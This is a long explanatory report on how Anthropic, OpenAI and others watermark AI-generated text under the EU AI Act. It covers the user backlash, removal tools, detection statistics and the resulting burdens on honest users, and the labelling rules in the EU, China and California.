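By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, and 103 of them had signed the section on marking, according to the European Commission. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also organisations that don't make chatbots, such as the airline Lufthansa, Barcelona's provincial council and several firms that sell marking technology. The Commission requires signatories to accept every commitment in a section they sign.

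Meta signed the Code although it had refused a year earlier to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models, saying that the rules would stifle innovation (Euronews, 2025). Google presented the Code as a continuation of its work on SynthID in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). Anthropic explained how it would mark Claude's text as the duty took effect, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

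Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were not on the November list, but they must still obey Article 50(2) if they provide generative AI in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page, companies that have not signed the Code must show that their own methods are equally adequate. The Commission expects them to compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and it warns that authorities may ask for more information. Signatories can expect supervisors to focus on whether they have kept their commitments, and a regulator may reduce a fine because a company followed the Code. Signing does not prove that a company complies, though, and companies that have not signed may still mark their text.

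## Anthropic's worldwide watermark and the reaction to it

Anthropic announced its text watermark on a help page on 10 August 2026, and the announcement made the news the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). The company promised an invisible watermark in text from new Claude models but did not describe the method, as Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026) complained. Some people guessed that it used hidden characters. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would use a version of Google's SynthID-Text and that nobody could trace the mark to a person, an organisation or a chat. By then some customers had already cancelled, and developers were offering tools to remove the mark.

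Anthropic's post of 14 August was still about future models, although some reports said marking had begun on 2 August, when the EU duty took effect. According to TechSpot, the first new models with the watermark were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. Much of the August uproar was therefore about a watermark that was probably not yet in the text users received.

### Why the mark is worldwide

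The watermark applies wherever Anthropic offers Claude, although the requirement behind it is European. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and will keep evaluating other approaches. Raschka found this puzzling, because the software adds the watermark as it generates the text, so Anthropic could in principle switch it on for European users only. One likely difficulty is that the company can see who requests a text but not who will read it. For example, an American firm may use Claude to write to customers in Dublin. OpenAI has nevertheless limited its text watermark to the EU.

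Anthropic now lists 19 models that carry the watermark, from Fable 5.2 back to the older Opus 3. The watermark appears in text from the Claude apps, the coding tool Claude Code and the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products on Claude. It also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Someone can therefore get watermarked text without opening Claude, by using another company's writing tool that runs on it.

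Customers cannot turn the watermark off. Michael Lopp, who writes books on management, reported in *RIP Claude* (Rands in Repose, 2026) that he found no opt-out on any plan, including the enterprise one.

### Proofread, translated and mixed text

A detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text, and the clarity of the mark depends on how many of the words Claude chose. SynthID-Text calculates its scores differently, but the green-list arithmetic from earlier gives a rough idea. In a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, 70% of the tokens Claude chose might be green, compared with 50% of the rest.

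| What Claude did | Tokens it chose | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| Translated the whole text | 1,000 | 12.6 |
| Wrote one long passage | 200 | 2.5 |
| Corrected the grammar | 50 | 0.6 |

About one unmarked text in four would score as high as the proofread one. The radio host Erick Erickson, who had switched to Claude for proofreading, complained that his own writing would now be marked as Claude's work. A column in GeekWire replied that punctuation fixes leave no room for a watermark. The writer Jeff Gamet worried that a sentence he had copied from Anthropic's website might get his whole post flagged, but the same arithmetic suggests that is unlikely.

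Polishing style is riskier than correcting grammar, because Claude may replace much of the author's wording. Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark* warns lawyers that a brief they wrote and sent to Claude for grammar, style or translation may carry the same type of signature as one Claude drafted. The warning is reasonable for style and translation, but it overstates the risk from grammar corrections.

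The table understates what a detector can do with mixed text. A detector that tests the 200-token passage separately gets a z of about 5.7, although one that tries many passages needs a higher threshold. Even a clear result for that passage doesn't show who wrote the other 800 tokens.

Anthropic says light edits to Claude's text probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a rewrite that changes every word will. The company adds that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is fair if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did it, the text is still entirely AI-generated.

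### Who can use the detector

Anthropic originally said it was working to let "users and other third parties" detect the mark. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider it would release a free detection API so anyone could check for the mark.

The text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. Selected businesses can use it to check their own Claude output when the AI Act requires them to. Everyone else can register interest. Anthropic's public checker, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, reads only the signed notes in files.

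The investor Bill Gurley objected in August that if only Anthropic could read the mark, the company would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor". The preview partly addresses his objection, since a newspaper or university can now run the test itself, but a freelance writer whose client accuses her of using AI still can't check her own article. Newspapers and universities also have to rely on Anthropic's detector, and as of mid-August the company had not published its rates of false positives or missed texts.

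The delay in opening the detector does not protect people who use Claude now. GeekWire's columnist points out that the marks don't expire, so a university could test a first-year student's essay two years after she hands it in.

### Writers who fear the mark

Kaur's CNN article *What does it mean to put a 'watermark' on AI text?* quoted a Reddit user who imagined an employer spotting the mark on a résumé and feared "a caste of 'dirty' creators". Lopp says he writes every word of his books himself and uses Claude for editing and research. He worried that pasting in even part of Claude's critique could mark his text, so he began setting up checks to keep Claude's wording out of his projects and prepared to cancel his subscription.

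Anthropic's answer, that the mark indicates processing and not authorship, won't satisfy readers who object to any use of AI. One of them told Lopp that nobody wants watered-down beer, however little water is in it. The philosopher writing for Monash Lens describes a more sympathetic case, in which a researcher who isn't a native English speaker has Claude put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The resulting paper would carry the same mark as a list of productivity tips that Claude wrote unaided.

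According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, some users admitted that they didn't want the mark to reveal their use of AI to clients or teachers who expected human work. Their complaint is a point in the watermark's favour. Daniel Susser, a philosopher at Cornell University, told Kaur that many other people don't know whether using AI is acceptable, because some employers press their staff to use it while others discourage it.

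Edwards blames social norms, not Anthropic, for false assumptions about marked text. She advises anyone whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark to avoid Claude. That is practical for a novelist but harder for a translator whose clients expect prices based on AI use.

Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky raised a different concern, saying that people should be able to have private thoughts "free of a digital trail". The watermark adds little to that problem because it doesn't identify the user and can be detected without stored conversations.

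### Does the watermark corrupt word choice?

John Gruber objected to the method itself in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on his blog Daring Fireball. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and he wants a model to choose the best word every time. A watermark must sometimes make a worse word more likely and the best word less likely, he says, so by definition it makes the text worse.

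This is a good argument against the green-list method, which Gruber describes, but not against the method Anthropic says it uses. Even without a watermark, a model doesn't always choose the best word, because the software draws at random from the likely ones. A distortion-free watermark doesn't change those odds. Someone who wants the top-ranked word every time should object to the random draw. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* recounts how its writer was at first as angry as Gruber but came to see that the real objection was to AI-generated text altogether.

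Gruber's criticism of the evidence is stronger. Anthropic cites Google's comparison of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in Gemini, but few people would click thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" was slightly better. Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality, and internal tests that found no effect on content, creativity or readability. 404 Media replies that these raters were not people who care about writing.

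The main reason to expect no loss is the mathematics of the undistorted method, not the ratings, although outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it uses that method.

Gruber also thinks a tool he pays for should choose words only for his benefit, but Claude watermarks its answers even in private conversations. This objection can't be resolved by testing whether the watermark affects quality.

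### The missing opt-out and the cancellations

An opt-out would satisfy Gruber, but it would defeat much of the watermark's purpose. In the earlier model, removing the mark would take almost no effort, because anyone with something to hide could switch it off. In the EU, an opt-out would presumably also break Article 50(2), which exempts certain kinds of output but not users who object to the mark.

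The case for an opt-out is stronger outside the EU. One person on X asked why a non-EU citizen should have a watermark on work from a paid subscription, and Anthropic's only answer has been that it has difficulty limiting the watermark by region. Anthropic could offer an opt-out for proofreading alone without losing much detection, but this wouldn't help users much either, because proofread text barely carries the watermark.

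Business Insider found dozens of posts on X from people who said they had cancelled Claude over the watermark, and it interviewed four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). One of the four had given up a plan that costs at least $100 a month. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Its statement covers only the first few days, but it is some evidence against AI companies' fear that the first to watermark would lose customers.

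Google had been watermarking Gemini's text since 2024 without a similar outcry, which Edwards finds strange. People were most likely reacting to Anthropic's announcement, since readers had not complained about any change in Gemini's prose.

### Removal tools that nobody could check

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* reported that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week. Guillaume Meyer, a Paris-based entrepreneur, built the best-known tool in about five hours, and it had collected more than 14,000 stars on GitHub. Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said he made one on the day of the announcement and gained 8,500 users in a day, a figure that Business Insider could not verify.

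These numbers show demand for removal tools, but they don't show that the tools worked. There was no public detector, and the first new models with the watermark were still weeks away. Someone who used a remover in mid-August may have had no watermark to remove, and had no way to check. Now that the watermark is in use, organisations in the private preview can test the tools' output, but the public still can't.

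Meyer said he was "all for content attribution" but objected to a mark that treats authorship as all or nothing. Sabrina Ramonov, who released another remover, wrote that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors". Bad actors can also use these removers.

### What the law says about removal

Edwards concludes that Meyer is not breaking the AI Act, because its marking duty applies to providers of AI systems and not to third parties. But Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde told Business Insider that if a removal tool uses AI to regenerate the text, the tool's provider may have to mark the new output. That would depend partly on whether the duty covers paraphrasing, which is unsettled.

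Anthropic's contracts might restrict the tool's developer more than the Act does. Its consumer terms forbid customers from bypassing its "protective measures", and Edwards thinks this could cover watermark removal. Anthropic could then suspend the developer's account or sue, though she doubts it would want the additional online hostility. Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University reads the terms more narrowly and sees no apparent ban on making or sharing such tools. But Anthropic's usage policy forbids people from passing off Claude's output as human work, so a user who removes the watermark for that purpose takes a risk even if the developer doesn't.

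Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act also makes it a crime to make or sell hacking tools, but Edwards thinks a watermark remover probably doesn't count as one, because ordinary text editors strip out metadata too and prosecutors would have to establish intent. She notes that California's AI Transparency Act will restrict large platforms from stripping watermarks but has no criminal provisions for individual developers.

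In Edwards's view, the feasibility clause in Article 50(2) means that Anthropic doesn't break the Act merely because people can remove its watermark. She thinks watermark removers pose no realistic legal threat to the company as long as it has chosen an over-protective solution. But that caution angered its users. Edwards points out that the Act's exemption for standard editing doesn't forbid a mark. Marking too much text doesn't risk breaching Article 50(2), whereas leaving edited text unmarked would require Anthropic to judge how much Claude had changed in each case, and a wrong judgement could put it in breach.

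Courts will have to decide what a mark proves. Edwards expects lawyers to cite removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks as evidence. That argument has little force when a mark is present, because tools that remove marks from Claude's text don't add them to text a person wrote. The defence would need to show a false positive, a forged mark or an innocent use such as translation. Removal tools do make a missing mark weaker evidence that Claude didn't write the text, but it was already weak evidence.

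Proof that someone used a watermark remover, which Edwards calls a smoking gun, is stronger evidence, but courts should be careful with it after the August backlash. A person may have used a remover on an honest translation because they feared what a client would think.

Edwards compares a watermark to a car's registration. The registered keeper may not have been driving when an accident happened, but the record is a useful starting point in law. A court could treat a watermark the same way if the writer had a real chance to explain it, for example by producing drafts. She worries that lower-court judges will lack the training and budget to assess the forensic evidence. She also worries that automated moderation will treat a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that a post is deceptive or even untrue.

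### The cost to honest users

The software engineer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, argued that Anthropic's approach "risks concentrating suspicion on ordinary and assistive users" while doing least against deliberate deception. Suppose a magazine accepts machine translations of its authors' own work but bans AI-written articles. It receives 60 submissions that Claude translated, 40 that Claude wrote and nobody changed, and 20 that Claude wrote and the senders reworded until the watermark was undetectable. If the detector finds 80% of the texts that still have a detectable watermark, it flags 48 permitted translations and 32 banned articles, but none of the 20 reworded ones.

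None of these is a false positive, since Claude chose the words in all 80. But 60% of the flagged authors followed the rules, and the 20 most careful rule-breakers are not on the list. The risk to honest users depends largely on what the editor does with the result. Rejecting every marked article would turn away more honest authors than cheats, while asking each flagged author for the original draft could clear most of the translators. The risk is smaller where a rule bans all AI use and everyone knows it, as under ICML's Policy A.

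If editors and employers treat the mark as proof of cheating, honest people also have a reason to remove it. Suppose a translator thinks there is a 2% chance that a client will check her work with a detector that finds 80% of marked texts. If the detector finds the mark, she will lose the client, which would cost her $500. Her expected loss from leaving the mark in is 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so if removal costs $2, she is better off removing it.

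The earlier example assumed that 700 of 1,000 AI texts came from people who had nothing to lose from detection. If half of those people also rewrote their texts when removal cost $2, the detector would find 280 texts instead of 560.

Susser and Gili Vidan, a historian of computing at Cornell, suggest that researchers could use watermarks to measure how much AI text is in circulation without accusing anyone, much as health officials test wastewater for Covid-19 without learning who is infected. This would give individual users no reason to remove the watermark. For Claude, the count would be a minimum because it would miss short and heavily reworded texts. It would also include translations of work that people wrote themselves.

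## OpenAI's text watermark, withheld in 2024 and released in part in 2026

OpenAI could have watermarked ChatGPT's text well before any law required it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had kept a working text watermark and a detector unreleased for about a year. OpenAI reportedly considered the method 99.9% effective on long enough passages. That figure is hard to compare with later results because "effective" could refer to missed texts, false alarms or both. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, the company was divided because releasing the tool seemed responsible but could also cost it money.

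### The reasons for holding it back

After the Journal's article, OpenAI confirmed that the tool existed and explained its hesitation to release it in an update to an older blog post. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*, the company said the detector worked well after small, local changes but poorly after translation or rewording by another model. OpenAI called it "trivial" for bad actors to get around.

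Its second technical reason was that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large number of texts.

The Journal reported the commercial reason for withholding the watermark. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use it less if it watermarked their text, and losing even a small part of that 30% would have been expensive. People don't always do what they say in surveys, and Anthropic saw no overall rise in cancellations in the first days after announcing its watermark, but OpenAI did not have that evidence in 2024.

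Of these reasons, easy removal makes a watermark less useful but isn't a harm in itself. If it had been the only problem, OpenAI could have released the tool and still caught careless users. To justify withholding it, the company also needed a drawback to releasing it, and it could point to three: false accusations, lost customers and stigma.

OpenAI was also looking at metadata, which it described as "particularly promising" in a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been*. But ChatGPT's users mostly copy plain text from a browser window, without any metadata.

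### Stigma for non-native speakers

OpenAI said its research suggested that a watermark could affect some groups more than others, for example by stigmatising a writing tool that is useful to non-native English speakers.

Watermark detection can be unfair to second-language writers even when its results are correct. A style detector can mistake a foreign student's own English for a machine's, but a watermark detector ignores style, so it is no more likely to flag an unaided essay by a Korean student than one by an American. Suppose 200 students are all allowed to use a chatbot to rewrite clumsy drafts, and 40 of them are writing in a second language. If 60% of those 40 use it and 15% of the other 160 do, each group hands in 24 watermarked essays. A lecturer who treats every watermark as suspicious will then suspect the second-language writers at four times the rate of their classmates, although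 nobody has broken a rule.

Light proofreading with AI leaves almost no watermark, so the burden falls on the people who need the most help. Mike Masnick likewise argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that the European rules fall hardest on those who benefit most from the tools. A more accurate detector would not solve this, and might make it slightly worse. A clear rule on which uses of AI are allowed would help, along with teachers who apply it.

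### What OpenAI released in October 2026

OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, 58 days before the EU's transition period for older systems ended. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, it still described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI would add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks, on every plan. Elsewhere, ChatGPT's text stays unmarked by default. Businesses anywhere that use OpenAI's models through the API can turn the watermark on for select models, but it is off by default. OpenAI was also working with cloud companies that resell its models.

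The API option lets small companies mark text without building their own watermark. A Spanish firm that sells a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, for example, has to mark the output and can now do so with a setting. But the firm still has to choose to turn it on, and a firm that doesn't know about the duty to mark text will go on producing unmarked text.

OpenAI did not say what makes text "eligible". Codex mostly writes software, which the Commission's guidelines exempt. Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, reported that the mark would cover code too, but OpenAI's own announcement mentions only text.

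OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. Weijie Su, an OpenAI researcher and one of the method's inventors, repeated the promise on X, and the company said it would add details to its technical report. Once the code is released, other researchers can test the method on their own models, as they already do with SynthID-Text.

### A watermark with a budget

Xiang Li, the technical report's first author, explained the method with a simplified example in an interview by Fan Xiaoli (2026) for the newspaper China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In it, a model is about to finish the sentence "The weather today is", and "warm" and "cold" each have a probability of 50%. Half of all possible keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the two words are still equally likely, so the watermark does not favour either.

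In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word. Sending the same prompt twice therefore tends to produce the same answer, which is a problem for a user who wants ten different slogans. In Li's example, by contrast, the model can still produce either word under any key.

textGrain measures this remaining freedom as entropy and sets a limit on how much of it the key may use up. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits. The key has therefore used about 12% of the freedom, where Aaronson's scheme would use all of it. A bigger budget gives a clearer mark and less variety.

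According to Fan, OpenAI found no practically meaningful loss of performance when it ran its Astra model on standard benchmarks with the watermark on. Li cautioned that settings tuned for English would need adjusting for Chinese. They may also need adjusting for languages such as Finnish or Hungarian, which matters because the watermark is on by default only for users in the EU.

The detector adds up token scores as Aaronson's does, and it counts each repeated phrase only once.

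Leaving the model some freedom makes the mark harder to find after editing, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved. They consider a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) still carries the mark, and in which the model gave a combined probability of about n^(−q) to all the words other than its favourite. In a long enough text, a detector can find textGrain's mark if

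p + q < 1/2,

and the mark from Aaronson's scheme if

2p + q < 1.

In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely word usually had a probability of 90%, q is 1/4. Ignoring constants, textGrain then needs about 10% of the marked positions to survive, and Aaronson's scheme needs about 3%. The theorem describes how the requirement grows with length and does not predict detection rates, but it suggests that textGrain is weakest on predictable text that has been heavily edited. Where several words were plausible, q is 0 and the two conditions are the same.

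Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to textGrain's design. They constructed a toy scheme that keeps just as much randomness and can still be detected in cases where textGrain can't. Giving textGrain more computation per token would also recover some of the difference.

### The published test results

OpenAI set its detector to aim for a false positive rate of 1%. It reported these results:

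| Text | Length | Editing | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 200 tokens (about 150 words) | None | About 80% |
| Psychology | 400 tokens (about 300 words) | None | About 95% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | None | 92% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | Synonyms for 10% of words | 66% |
| Editing test | 400 tokens | Synonyms for 25% of words | 17% |

Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower" because a proof or a formula leaves little choice of words. Rijo reports that the pattern mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates a whole text.

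The 80% at 200 tokens is about twice what Nemecek and colleagues found for the public version of SynthID-Text at the same length. However, the two tests used different models and texts, and psychology is a favourable subject because there are many ways to say the same thing. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison.

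In 2024, Li ran a similar editing test on Aaronson's scheme, and replacing 5% of the tokens with synonyms lowered detection from 88% to 65%. Detection of textGrain fell by about as much after twice as many changes. The new method may not explain all of this apparent improvement, because Li's test used a small set-up in which the model's choices were fairly predictable.

A longer text could make up for the fall to 17%. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, replacing a quarter of the words removed about 63% of the signal, and the detector would need roughly 3,000 tokens, or 2,200 words, to get back to 92%. A dissertation chapter is long enough, but a homework answer isn't. The estimate doesn't apply to a text that another model has reworded from start to finish, because far less of the signal is left.

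### A thousand essays

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of about 300 words, and 100 of them carry OpenAI's watermark. With a 1% false positive rate, the detector wrongly flags 9 of the 900 unmarked essays. If nobody has edited the watermarked essays, it correctly flags 95 of them, so 91% of its 104 flags are right.

If all 100 students replaced a quarter of the words, the detector would find 17 marked essays and still wrongly flag 9 others, so only 65% of its 26 flags would be right. False flags would make up a larger share of the total because editing removes correct flags and leaves the number of false ones unchanged.

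The share also depends on how many essays carry the mark in the first place:

| Marked essays among 1,000 | Flags that are right, unedited (95% found) | Flags that are right, edited (17% found) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 15% |
| 100 | 91% | 65% |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |

In a class where almost nobody uses ChatGPT, half the flags are wrong even under ideal conditions. A teacher rarely knows which row applies, or whether a student edited the text.

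Passing the check is even weaker evidence when the work has been edited. In the 17% case, 974 essays pass, and 83 of them are watermarked, so passing lowers the chance that an essay is watermarked only from 10% to 8.5%.

A flag on a short essay gives a school good reason to ask the student for notes and earlier drafts, but not to fail anyone. Nine of the flagged students did not use ChatGPT's wording at all, and some of the others may have used it in a way the school allows. Li told Fan that a mark can prompt further checking but can't show how much of a text a person wrote.

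The university could ask for a stricter threshold. If the detector allowed only one false alarm in 10,000, the expected number of wrongly flagged essays would fall from 9 to 0.09. On the bell-curve assumption, the detector would still find about 60 of the 100 unedited essays, but only about one of the edited ones. However, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark, so the university can't tell a score that barely passed from one that would almost never occur by chance.

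Courts need that information more than schools do. With a 1% false positive rate, the chance that ChatGPT produced the text is 65% in the edited example, but a lawyer may tell a judge that it is 99%. A civil court, which decides what is more likely than not, might accept 65% if it trusted the assumptions behind it, but a criminal court should not convict on 91%. In either court, the judge would have to ask how common AI text is in similar cases and what other evidence led someone to check the text.

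A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is text watermarking a lost cause?* pointed out that court cases, threatening letters and an organisation's enforcement of its own rules have different requirements. The commenter expected watermarks to stay useful socially and legally for quite some time, even if they are a lost cause analytically.

### Who should be able to run the detector

OpenAI decides case by case which researchers and expert organisations may use its text detector, but it lets anyone check images and audio. The EU's Code of Practice allows this kind of restriction for plain text. The text detector doesn't identify the user or reveal prompts or conversations.

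The company's stated reason is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", and the essay example supports it. Thousands of teachers, employers and others would paste in short passages, most of them unmarked, and treat every result as proof. An expert running the same test would get the same share of false flags, but would be more likely to know that and look for other evidence.

Open access would also help people who want to remove or forge the mark. But *DHMark* (2026) considers a secret key acceptable only when a platform moderates its own content, and less suitable for public accountability.

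People who can't detect the watermark have a good complaint. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), Brittney Ball uses the term "Machine-Only Transparency" for cases where a provider satisfies the law in full but the reader learns nothing from the mark. Aaronson, who began the watermarking work at OpenAI, told EUobserver on 2 December, the day the transition period ended, that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools (Byrne, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

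OpenAI could open the detector in stages. It could refuse passages below a certain length, limit how often each person may use it, and report a score with an explanation instead of just a yes or no. Accused students could at least have the right to a repeat test by an approved organisation. Cryptography may eventually help too. *DHMark* is one of several proposals for letting people check for a mark without being able to insert one, which Aaronson did not know how to do in 2023. Some of these schemes hide a long signature in the text and have to recover it reliably, which is difficult when people edit the text.

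### The technology or the law

In 2024 OpenAI objected that rewording and translation defeat text watermarks, and they still mostly defeat textGrain, the watermark it released in 2026. textGrain gives users more varied answers than Aaronson's scheme would, and it may give a clearer signal than some rivals. The worry about non-native speakers also remains.

The law did change, and in a note added in October to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI says it is extending its marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". Earlier in the year, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI had tied its plans for text to its commitments under the Code, which it says it helped to develop. Anthropic also says that it and several other major providers are adding watermarks because of the Act.

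OpenAI turned the watermark on by default only where the law requires one, although it has the same technology everywhere. That is better evidence of its reasons than its statements are. If better technology had prompted the release, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to leave out Canada or Japan. The company says a regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". That is a sensible way to introduce something with known faults, but OpenAI could have run such a trial at any time since 2023 and didn't.

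The law also removed much of the commercial objection to watermarking in the EU, where OpenAI's main rivals must mark their text too. American customers could still switch to a rival that doesn't mark its text, and OpenAI has not watermarked the text it generates for them.

The legal duty seems to have been decisive for OpenAI. Google began marking Gemini's text in 2024 without one, but unlike OpenAI, it didn't face newspaper reports of a survey suggesting that nearly a third of its users might cut back. This explanation will be tested if OpenAI ever makes the watermark a default in a country that doesn't require it.

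## Rules on telling readers that a text is AI-generated

Readers can learn from a watermark that a text is AI-generated only if someone checks the text with a detector. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires a disclosure that readers can see. It covers deployers that use AI to generate or alter a text and publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They don't have to disclose the use of AI if the text has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

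AI companies had a transition period for watermarks, but publishers had none for labels. A text released in September 2026 needed a label even if a chatbot had written it in June.

### Which texts need a label

The European Commission's guidelines count a text as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, with or without paying. A small closed chat group or a company's internal network doesn't qualify. The text must also convey knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may want to debate. The Commission gives these examples:

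| Needs a label unless the exception applies | Needs no label |
|---|---|
| A newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council decision | A fantasy novel |
| Parts of a lifestyle article, altered by AI, on how diets affect a disease | A product description with no claims about matters such as health or safety |
| A listed company's report with information for investors | A consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law |
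| A weather service's storm warning on social media | A chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see |

The last example excludes a lot of AI-generated text. If a million people each ask a chatbot about an election, none of the answers counts as published, although those readers know that a chatbot wrote them.

The duty falls on organisations and professionals that use AI ("deployers"), so a private person who posts AI-written political essays as a hobby doesn't have to label them. A newspaper is a deployer, but its individual journalists are not. Social media platforms that only host other people's posts aren't deployers either. Publishers outside the EU must comply if they expect people in the EU to read the text.

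### The editorial exception

A publisher can leave the label off only if it meets two conditions. First, someone with relevant knowledge must have examined the substance of the text and checked its facts, or a responsible editor must have exercised real power to change or reject it. Second, a person or organisation must take ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, with contact details that readers can easily find.

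Spell-checking, cursory approval and review by another AI system are not enough to qualify for the exception. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. The Commission says academic peer review can count. A journal presumably could not rely on peer review if the reviewer had simply pasted in a chatbot's output.

Under the Code of Practice by Bontcheva and colleagues, news organisations that already follow editorial standards can use their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures for review. They don't have to document each review, which spares a small charity a lot of paperwork but may leave a regulator with no record of whether anyone read a particular article.

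The exception also changes what a label means. According to the Code, labels tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. But a publisher can avoid the label by checking the facts and taking responsibility for the text, so a compulsory label is a sign that nobody did both. Readers would be right to treat such a text with more caution. A newspaper can also have a chatbot write an entire article and not tell readers, as long as an editor has properly checked it.

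### The EU icons

Signatories can use a free EU icon or an equivalent label of their own. The icon shows the letters "AI". One version adds "generated", another adds "modified", and a third leaves room for the publisher's own wording. On a text, the label can go near the headline or at the top, where readers will see it without clicking on anything. If AI produced only part of the text, the publisher may label just that part.

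In user tests across several member states, people easily noticed all the label designs, but the versions with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice. The Code says the study will be published but gives no figures. Even when people notice a label, they may not judge the text any better.

Of the 266 organisations that had signed the Code by 18 November, 163 had not signed the section on marking. They presumably signed for the labelling rules.

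### China's visible and hidden labels

China began enforcing compulsory labels on AI-generated content on 1 September 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025). Article 3 lists text first among the kinds of content the rules cover (Sidley, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). AI services must add both a visible and a hidden label to text, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

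According to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), the visible label can be the letters "AI", for instance as a superscript, and the hidden label is metadata. People who post AI content online must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

The chatbot Qingyan, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. Deleting that disclaimer is easier than rewriting the text, and pasting the text elsewhere removes the metadata that could identify it as AI-generated. China prohibits tampering with labels, so for copied text its system depends heavily on catching and punishing people who remove them. Caixin Global reports that companies and platforms have also adopted detection tools.

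Yu, who heads a technology bureau at China's internet regulator, defends the country's labeling rules partly on the grounds that they help establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from (Geopolitechs, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). The EU's rules have a narrower aim. The European Commission's guidelines say that marking and detection concern how content was created, and that companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose (PPC Land, 2026).

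### Why California's act leaves text out

As written, California's AI Transparency Act covers AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, describes this scope correctly. Edwards, however, writes that from 2027 the act will require large platforms to watermark AI-generated text and offer a free tool to detect the mark.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) sets disclosure and detection duties only for image, video and audio content, or a combination of these. The duties cover a hidden disclosure, an optional visible label and a free detection tool. The act defines generative AI more broadly, as systems that can produce "text, images, video, and audio", which seems to include text-only chatbots. The company behind such a chatbot could therefore be subject to the act but have no content it must mark.

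A 2025 amendment requires large platforms, from January 2027, to check the "content" they distribute for provenance data. It doesn't limit "content" to particular media, so it might cover a signed text document, but it doesn't oblige anyone to mark text. A further amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and still requires hidden disclosures only in images, video and audio, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

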